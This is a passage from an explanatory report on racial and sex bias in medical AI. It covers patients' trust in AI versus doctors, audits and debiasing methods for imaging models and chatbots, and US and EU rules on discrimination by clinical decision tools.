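The reminders made people more receptive to AI, though they still generally preferred a human. Wang attributes the change to a belief that bias is a fundamentally human failing. People who had seen a reminder also rated AI higher on "integrity", but this measure combines fairness and trustworthiness, so it can't show whether one changed without the other.

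These reminders covered only human bias. Patients may become more willing to use AI without becoming better informed if they learn that doctors can be sexist but not that Gemini and DeepSeek models gave women less urgent triage levels than men. Lehigh University's article does say that developers should reduce bias in the material they use to train medical AI.

### Reasons for distrust

People may still prefer doctors, even if many think AI is less biased, because they fear that a machine will treat them as an average case and ignore what is particular about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed this explanation, called uniqueness neglect, in 2019. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) summarises their experiments, in which people were less willing to book an appointment with an automated provider, would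 pay significantly more for a human one, and thought AI was less able to take account of their unique characteristics.

Robertson and colleagues then tested which kinds of information would make AI more attractive. In early 2021 they asked 2,675 American adults to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea. Participants chose between a specialist, Dr Williams, and a clinic where a nurse would take samples and an AI system would make the diagnosis. Overall, 47% chose the AI clinic. The researchers randomly added or left out several statements about the clinic.

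| Statement about the AI clinic | Odds ratio for choosing it | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Studies show that it is more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | 1.24 to 1.77 |
| A trained counsellor will listen to you for 45 minutes | 1.27 | 1.07 to 1.52 |
| Your doctor already recommends it to all patients | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| It uses 36 measurements to tailor its advice to you | 1.11 | about 0.93 to 1.32 |
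| Doctors can be racially biased, but tests ensure that its advice is not | 1.10 | about 0.92 to 1.31 |

A promise to listen had a significant effect, but a promise to tailor the advice did not, even though tailoring addresses uniqueness neglect directly. Perhaps patients who fear that a machine will ignore them want somebody to listen to them more than they want extra measurements. However, the two estimates are close enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

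In interviews before the experiment, several patients, especially non-White ones, described times when health workers had not listened to them or had treated them badly. A machine can have an advantage here if it has more time for patients. Rojahn and colleagues cite research by Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack in which a virtual nurse explained discharge instructions to hospital patients. Over a third preferred it for this task, while 26% preferred a human. Patients said it gave them time and attention that busy staff had not.

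The statement about racial bias resembles the reminders that Isaac and colleagues used, so its weak effect is surprising. One sentence in a long description may be less memorable than a recalled personal experience of bias. The experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit. If half of patients would choose the AI clinic anyway, an effect at the upper end of the margin would raise that share to about 57%.

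Labelling medical advice as coming from AI can lower people's opinion of it, even when the advice is the same. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies with 2,280 participants in total. Everyone read the same answers to patients' medical questions, but the researchers attributed them to a physician, an AI or a physician using AI. Participants rated the answers as less reliable, less empathetic and less worth following when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a physician. Reis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, uniqueness neglect and a feeling that AI is dehumanising.

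*Understanding resistance to medical AI* (2021) describes research by Cadario and colleagues, who found that people see algorithms as black boxes but overestimate how well they understand the way doctors make decisions. Brief explanations that made people feel they understood medical AI increased their willingness to use it. That feeling could also be mistaken, so greater willingness to use AI doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement.

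Some reasons for trust and distrust have nothing to do with bias. For *Healthcare Voice AI Assistants*, Zhan, Abdi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people who used voice assistants such as Alexa. They linked trust in a health assistant to its usefulness, the credibility of its information, security and privacy, among other factors, but did not ask about neutrality. Familiarity doesn't seem to be removing people's doubts. In polls by SSRS for Ohio State University's medical centre, the share of Americans open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026.

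### Patients who have met discrimination

Rossi and colleagues asked participants how often they had experienced discrimination in medical settings. The odds of trusting a recommendation were 17% lower for each standard deviation above the average in reported discrimination. The job and loan experiments suggest that patients whom clinicians have treated unfairly might welcome a machine, but these patients might also distrust anything a hospital offers them.

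This result combines recommendations from doctors alone, doctors with calculators and doctors with AI. It shows that people who reported more discrimination trusted medical advice less whatever its source, but it does not show whether they distrusted AI in particular. Testing that would require comparing the size of the effect across the three sources, which the researchers recommend for future studies. People who reported more discrimination were, however, no less likely to say they would follow the advice.

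Race is an imperfect guide to such experiences, and its relationship with trust in AI varies between minority groups. Robertson and colleagues report that Black respondents had lower odds of choosing the AI clinic than White respondents (odds ratio 0.73), while Native American respondents had higher odds (1.37). If half of White respondents chose AI, these ratios would mean that 42% of Black respondents and 58% of Native American respondents did.

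Both differences were statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for trust in doctors, hospitals and AI companies. Before that adjustment, the odds ratios were 0.84 and 1.26, and chance could explain either. More Black than White respondents said they trusted AI companies (57% compared with 49%), which probably explains why the adjustment widened the gap between them. A Black respondent was less likely to choose AI than a White respondent with the same level of trust, but there is only weak evidence that Black patients as a whole choose it less. Political and religious views had larger associations, with odds ratios of 0.65 for conservatives and 0.64 for people who considered religion important.

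Telling Black respondents that the AI had been tested for racial bias did not clearly change their choices (odds ratio 1.17, with a margin from about 0.8 to 1.7). That analysis included only 479 Black respondents, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

Black Americans also express more scepticism in surveys about other uses of AI. The news site Capital B reports a Pew survey on hiring. Among people who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 47% of Black respondents thought AI could improve matters, compared with 54% of White and Hispanic respondents and 64% of Asian respondents. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 45% of Black respondents and 25% of White respondents considered financial algorithms unfair.

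The most recent data on medical AI, however, don't show that minority patients are always the most wary. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on the same June 2026 survey as the chatbot figures. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know when AI makes a diagnosis, analyses a scan or explains a laboratory result. Sixty per cent of white adults felt they had little or no say over whether AI was used in their care, compared with 43% of Black adults and 40% of Hispanic adults. Neither question measures trust, and someone who wants to know when AI is used may still plan to accept it.

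### Less outrage at an algorithm

The belief that machines have no prejudices can also affect how people react after a machine discriminates. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested this in eight studies about hiring. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human specialist or an algorithm gave them lower ratings in the first screening of applications. The versions were otherwise identical. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 100 in the first two studies, which had 230 and 770 participants after exclusions.

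| | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women (first study) | 80 | 89 |
| Was objective (first study) | 51 | 25 |
| Had a prejudiced motive (first study) | 54 | 72 |
| Made participants feel outraged (second study) | 61 | 73 |

Participants recognised that the algorithm had discriminated, and they were still fairly outraged. But they thought it was less prejudiced than the human, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The second study found no significant difference in outrage among its first 240 participants, so the researchers publicly registered a plan to recruit more, then did so. Five further experiments support the finding, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, where the effect was smaller. The pattern also appeared among employees of Norwegian technology firms.

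People were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They gave companies less credit when an algorithm, rather than employees, reduced gender inequality. If the same is true of hospitals, they have less reason to check their programs for bias.

Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson's *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (2022), however, reports four studies with 1,252 participants in which people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, but the short conference summary doesn't explain why the results differ. The machine heuristic evidently doesn't determine how people interpret every case.

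People harmed by an algorithm may react differently from onlookers. In Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's study of business settings such as finance and hiring, racial minorities, women and older adults responded more negatively to a company when its algorithm disadvantaged their own group. This was particularly true if the cause was unrepresentative training data or the use of a proxy, such as postcode for race, because participants saw these as the kind of sorting by social group that humans do. Black patients might therefore react strongly to learning that a hospital had used cost as a proxy for medical need. The study didn't compare algorithms with human decision-makers, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people would be angrier at a person than at an algorithm.

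None of these experiments counted complaints or concerned medicine. Less outrage plausibly leads to fewer complaints, but patients often don't even know that a program was involved. Yam and colleagues found that 16% of American adults thought a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, 37% thought none had and 46% weren't sure. Patients may suspect a doctor of prejudice after a rude remark, but they have no such sign when a program sets their triage score one level too low, and they can't tell that the score is unfair without seeing other patients' scores.

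### Telling patients about measured bias

Disclosure would give patients information they could act on, and 72% of the adults in the same survey considered it very or extremely important that a provider tell them about AI. But patients who know only that a provider uses AI still don't know how well it works for people like them. Good information should raise patients' trust in a system that serves them well and lower it in one that doesn't.

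Studies have had mixed results on whether people trust AI more when told it is accurate. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to choose AI when given evidence that it was more accurate. Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a December 2024 survey in which 3,000 American adults chose between pairs of imaginary medical visits. Saying that the AI performed at least as well as specialists raised the probability of choosing a visit by up to 32.5%, and the presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4%. Respondents also preferred AI trained on representative data. But in an experiment by Juravle and colleagues, cited by Rojahn and colleagues, learning that AI had outperformed a doctor hardly changed people's trust in it.

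Telling people how accurate an AI system is can lower their trust in it, even when the figure sounds favourable. Vicente and Matute describe experiments by Kim and Song, set outside medicine, in which some people were told that an AI system was 80% accurate, others that it had a 20% error rate, and others nothing about its performance. Both kinds of information reduced trust and made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations. People who are told nothing may assume that a machine is almost always right, as the machine heuristic would predict, so 80% is lower than they expected. The drop in trust would be useful if they had trusted the system too much. A warning like Vicente and Matute's may stop people from copying some of a system's mistakes, but if it also made patients reject correct advice, it could do more harm than good.

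Information about bias is also hard to use, because a patient can't tell from a gap between groups which option is better for them. Suppose a program and a hospital's doctors miss an illness at the following rates.

| Illness missed | Program | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 10% | 15% |
| Black patients | 20% | 25% |

The hospital could truthfully warn that the program misses the illness twice as often in Black patients as in White patients. A Black patient who chose a doctor because of that warning would raise their chance of a missed diagnosis from 20% to 25%. Telling patients only that doctors are biased would be just as incomplete. Patients need both the program's and the doctors' error rates for their group, and may still reasonably object to the program's higher error rate for Black patients.

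None of these studies gave patients such a comparison. An experiment could show some patients figures in which the program is better for their group, show others figures in which doctors are better, and give the rest no figures. If the information corrects trust, the first set of patients should choose the program more often than those given no figures, and the second set less often. If the information only lowers trust, both sets should choose the program less often.

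Hospitals would also need reliable figures to show them. Even the comparison of CheXzero with radiologists probably included too few X-rays of Black patients to produce reliable ones.

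## Whether biased systems are easier to correct than biased clinicians

Error rates for each group of patients are much easier to measure in software than in clinicians. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that this makes algorithms a possible remedy for discrimination as well as a threat. They start from the difficulty of proving that a person has discriminated. For example, a doctor who gives a Black patient a weaker painkiller can usually offer a medical reason, and may sincerely believe it.

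Software gives an investigator more to examine than a doctor does. Its developers have to choose what it predicts, which facts about patients it may use and how to train it, and an investigator with the records can check each choice separately. The investigator can also test software on far more cases than any doctor could judge. Testing it on half a million cases with Black patients and half a million with White patients would measure a gap between the groups on those cases to within about 0.2 percentage points. If the developer then changes the program, the investigator can test it on the same million cases again.

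Mullainathan compared two of his studies in a 2019 *New York Times* article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. The résumé experiment took months of covert work and suggested no obvious way to change the employers' behavior. The study of the cost score was mostly a statistical exercise, and changing the label removed most of the bias in a trial version.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) say in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that these benefits depend on changes to law and regulation. They warn that algorithms as people now use them can increase the risk of discrimination.

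### Training and protocols for clinicians

Training is the usual remedy for biased clinicians, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences: II* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) tested nine short exercises on 6,321 people. All nine reduced implicit bias immediately, but none had an effect a few hours to a few days later. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants, mainly students. The procedures changed scores on implicit tests slightly, but those changes did not explain any changes in behaviour. Doctors' implicit bias scores also don't predict their decisions well, so a course that lowers the scores may not help patients.

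Correcting specific false beliefs could work better, but a hospital would struggle to find out. To test whether a course had halved a five-point racial gap in treatment, it would need about 2,500 clinicians, half of whom had taken the course, each answering 20 cases. That estimate uses the same assumptions as the earlier experiment with 160 clinicians. The hospital would then have to repeat the test to learn whether the effect lasted. An auditor could run the equivalent test on a program in an afternoon.

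There is better evidence for protocols, because they change what clinicians do without having to change what they think. *Eliminating Health Care Disparities With Mandatory Clinical Decision Support* (Lau, Haider and colleagues, 2015) studied a computerised checklist at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Doctors had to enter each patient's risk factors for blood clots, and the computer recommended a preventive treatment. Before the checklist, the share of trauma patients who got the right preventive treatment differed by about 13 percentage points between Black and White patients. Afterwards the difference was about one point, and the share had risen in both groups. The study compared two periods at one hospital, so other changes may have contributed. But the result fits the Californian finding that a fixed routine protected undertriaged heart-attack patients from delay.

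Anyone can read, test and rewrite a protocol, which is the main advantage Kleinberg and colleagues see in algorithms. Protocols also share the main danger of algorithms, which is that one biased rule can affect many patients. The race term in the kidney formula was part of a standard rule, and laboratories across the country applied it to Black patients for years. Protocols are also less useful for complaints like back pain, where good doctors disagree about treatment.

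### What can stop an audit from working

The owner of a program can refuse auditors the access they need. Anyone can send descriptions of invented patients to a public chatbot, but what a program is built to predict is often a trade secret. An outsider who didn't know that a score predicted cost might never think to compare it with how ill patients were. Developers don't reliably audit their own programs. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a survey of AI decision support tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which no tool came with an evaluation of bias.

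Inspecting the target also helps less with an LLM, because its developers never chose a clinical outcome for it to predict. The auditor can still compare its answers but can't rely on its stated reasons. The triage teams' decisions, for example, varied with race, but their explanations never mentioned it.

A flaw in a widely used program affects many hospitals at once. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 20% of the Black patients who have it, and their mistakes are unrelated. A Black patient with the disease who sees both doctors has a 4% chance that neither finds it. If the patient instead visits two hospitals that use the same program, which also misses 20% of these cases and gives the same answer each time, the chance stays at 20%. Doctors' mistakes overlap too, as the dermatologists' did, so the real difference is smaller. Wide use also makes a correction more valuable, because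 one update can help every hospital that uses the program.

Updates can also undo a correction. An audit applies to one version of a model with particular settings, and the company may replace that version without telling the hospital. In the physicians' trial of GPT-4, the same prompts produced different triage advice a year later. If the company has withdrawn the old version, no one can test it again for a patient who suspects discrimination. Before signing a contract, a hospital can require notice of changes and continued access to old versions.

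Even a sound audit may not predict what happens when clinicians use the program. The image reader that was equally accurate on all skin tones still widened the gap among primary care doctors. Hospitals therefore need a record of what the software advised and what the clinician decided. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes one from Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the figure to 84%. Those figures don't compare groups of patients, but the same record broken down by race and sex could show whose requests the AI wrongly held up and whose the reviewers then failed to approve.

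### Changing the training or the threshold

The simplest way for developers to reduce a known gap is to rebalance the training data. If 90% of the images show White patients, mistakes on the other 10% add little to the total error that training reduces. Drawing images from each group equally often gives those mistakes more weight. However, the network then trains repeatedly on the same few images from the smaller groups, and may memorise them instead of learning what the disease looks like.

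A more elaborate method trains the model to reduce error in the worst-served group. After each batch of images, the training program calculates the average error in each group and increases the weight of the group with the larger error. In a simple version, it multiplies each group's weight by *e* raised to the power of that group's error. If the error is 0.4 for Black patients and 0.2 for White patients, equal weights become about 55% and 45%. Later batches shift the weights further as long as the difference persists.

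Methods designed to help the worst-served group may not be worth the extra effort. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods and found that these did no better than simple rebalancing. But even when the underlying image models had learned from racially balanced data, Lotfinia and colleagues still found racial differences in false alarms. Adding new and more varied photographs, as in the skin cancer study, gives a network information it can't get from repeats of old ones.

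Setting a separate threshold for each group requires no retraining, and the extra false alarms it causes are easy to calculate. For example, a program might have an AUC of 0.92 in both groups but miss 10% of ill White patients and 20% of ill Black patients, because it gives all Black patients slightly lower scores. If the scores follow bell curves of the same width, then among 1,000 Black patients, 100 of them ill, a lower threshold would cut missed cases from 20 to 10 and raise false alarms from about 110 to about 210. Each false alarm would need a follow-up, so the change may be worthwhile if the follow-up is a second look at the image, but not if it is a biopsy.

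Using a separate threshold for each race is also disparate treatment, and it requires the hospital to know each patient's race. If the lower scores come from something other than race, such as the type of X-ray machine, the hospital can avoid both problems by setting a threshold for each machine.

Developers can instead try to remove the demographic signal. They train a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal description of the image, and penalise the first network whenever the prediction is right. The first network gradually learns to produce descriptions that contain less information about the group. This kind of correction removed most of MedImageInsight's age gap in missed blood clots, but it can discard useful information, because age affects which diseases a patient is likely to have.

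Neither multicalibration nor any of these methods can repair a bad label. Relabelling and removing a harmful race term both address the cause of the bias, but someone has to find that cause first.

### Prompts and checking steps for language models

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial LLM, so most attempts to correct one change the prompt or add a step that checks the answer. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that seven of the 24 studies it reviewed had tried a correction, and six of the seven reported smaller disparities. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because several of the seven studies didn't involve medical decisions (one dealt with legal text and another with predicting emotions) and researchers are more likely to publish a correction that works.

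*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports no correction for multiple comparisons, which weakens its apparent evidence that asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for step-by-step reasoning removes bias. The table gives the number of race and sex comparisons under each prompt, and how many would look significant at the 5% level if the models treated everyone equally.

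| Prompt | Comparisons | Significant differences found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96 | 10 | about 5 |
| Repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results | 96 | 4 | about 5 |
| Reason step by step | 96 | 0 | about 5 |

The study found 14 significant differences, about as many as chance alone would produce. Each group appears in several comparisons, so one unusual result can produce a cluster of significant differences under one prompt and none under another. The models may have had no bias for the step-by-step prompt to remove.

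*Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) tested eight older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on the Q-Pain cases. It compared a plain question, one with worked examples, and one with examples that also explained the reasoning. The prompt with explanations gave the smallest differences between groups on average, but it made GPT-4 less fair on chronic cancer pain.

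Part of that improvement probably came from the models approving pain medication more often. With the explanations, Gemma refused it less than 0.2% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a difference between groups. That is a good result for these cases, in which the expert favoured treatment for everyone, but the same prompt might lead to opioids for patients who don't need them. In *EQUITRIAGE*, step-by-step reasoning also made four of five triage models more sensitive to the patient's identity, so a hospital can't assume that it reduces bias.

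A checking step gives the model outside information before it answers. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2025) tested such a step with DeepSeek V3, running ten emergency cases ten times for each of four racial groups. The model first searched the web and listed possible diagnoses. It then consulted a library of real cases with experts' answers, which it was instructed to give 90% of the weight in its final list.

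The average difference between racial groups in the ranking of the experts' main diagnoses fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places, but some of the study's other measures did not improve. On its own, DeepSeek had shown no significant difference in any of the cases, so there was little bias to correct. The library could also have made the task easier. If it contained the test cases or very similar ones, the model could have copied the expert's list whatever the patient's race. A hospital's new patients won't already have an expert's list in the library, and the study doesn't show how the method performs on a case unlike any in it.

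### Corrections that fail at another hospital

The hardest test for the view that software is easy to fix is probably whether a correction still works at another hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined this in a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of chest X-ray models trained in Boston. They applied several corrections, including rebalancing, training for the worst-served group and removing demographic signal. These worked well at the original hospital, where some models had much smaller gaps with little loss of accuracy.

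The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. For some combinations of disease and patient group, the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest on the new data. For others the relationship was weak or reversed, as with collapsed lungs in Black women and White men. A developer who chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston could have sent other hospitals one of the less fair models.

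Suppose Black patients at one hospital more often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, and the network gives those images lower scores. A lower threshold for Black patients might cancel the effect there. At a second hospital, where Black patients and other patients use the portable machine equally often, there is no such effect to cancel, so the lower threshold produces more false alarms for Black patients.

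Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models whose internal representations contained less information about patients' demographics tended to have smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals. Choosing a model this way worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. But this tendency across many models doesn't guarantee a small gap for any one of them, so each hospital still has to test the model on its own patients. A small hospital may need years to collect enough ill patients from each group.

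### Equality by making results worse

A developer can also close a gap in a way that helps nobody. Suppose a program misses an illness in 10% of White patients and 20% of Black patients. Making it miss 20% in both groups would close the gap. But with 1,000 ill patients in each group, the number missed would rise from 300 to 400, and no Black patient would be better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of argument against equality the levelling-down objection.

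Few developers would do this deliberately, but a training method that penalises only the gap between groups can have the same effect. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found that the methods that equalised results between groups did so by making them worse for every group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers should instead improve results for the groups that do badly, and set minimum standards that no group may fall below. Anyone who reports a smaller gap should also report each group's error rate before and after the correction, so that levelling down is easy to spot.

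The objection has less force when patients compete for a fixed number of places. In the care management programme, giving fewer places to White patients left more for Black patients who were sicker, so each loss benefited someone. Misreading one patient's X-ray does not help any other patient. It is hard to believe that a hundred missed diagnoses could be justified, even if equality matters in itself or a visible gap damages trust.

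### Who must check for discrimination

In the United States, the main duty falls on the organisations that use a tool rather than on its developer. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health care, and a 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this to patient care decision support tools. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024) lists the organisations the regulation covers, including providers that receive Medicare payments and others that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds directly or indirectly. These organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* counts formulas, calculators and risk scores among the tools, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*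 adds paper triage flowcharts.

Besides the general ban, the regulation places two continuing duties on organisations. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each such tool (CustomsMobile, 2024, text as of February 2026). Neither duty specifies a test or an acceptable gap.

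A hospital's duty to look for discrimination depends on a tool's inputs, which is a weakness. The cost score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to consider it even though it left out race. An X-ray reader that receives only the image arguably has no input that measures race, although such networks can recognise race very accurately. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the X-ray reader, but the hospital has no clear duty to check whether it discriminates.

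Enforcement is also uncertain. The American College of Radiology noted that around the time the duties took effect, HHS had changed its priorities, removed several online guides to compliance and begun a large reorganisation. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a further change that year, a rule that stops the department from using disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programmes. The cost score's bias was a disparate impact, since the score applied one rule to everybody. Section 1557 is a separate law, so the change doesn't by itself repeal the duties on decision support tools. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital accused of using a similar score would probably argue that the narrower standard now applies.

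Developers are also about to lose a duty to disclose information about their predictive tools. Since January 2025, federally certified health software with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, including the training data, known risks and measured performance. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that they also covered how developers had validated the tool across demographic groups. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that over 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified health software.

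A new rule, HTI-5, ends the AI disclosures and the requirement that developers manage the risks of these tools. HHS published the rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still ends the AI disclosures.

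Nonalgorithmic sets out the office's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance was expensive, and the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule already deal with safety and bias. Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the labels mainly served the committees that choose and monitor a hospital's software. This is a strong reply, since a nurse on a busy ward could not be expected to audit the training data. Many decision support tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for them.

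From late December, American hospitals must look for discrimination, but federal certification rules will not require their suppliers to provide the information they need. A large hospital can demand the same 31 facts in its contract, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and fewer people who could interpret the answers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) warned in August that the government was weakening oversight just when clinical AI needed more. The rules for chatbots are even less settled. Reuter's *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (2026) reports that in August the FDA was still asking for views on how to regulate generative AI in patient care.

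The European Union's AI Act places more of the burden on developers. Xing and Gouliev explain that a medical system can count as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as certain medical devices, or because the Act lists its use as high-risk, as it does for triaging emergency patients. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep records, allow human oversight and meet accuracy standards. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Because nobody can measure a racial gap without knowing patients' race, the Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. Hospitals that use the systems also have some duties.

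Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, the duties were to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, including emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital buying such a system should check which date applies to it, and ask for the developer's bias tests even if the law doesn't require them yet.
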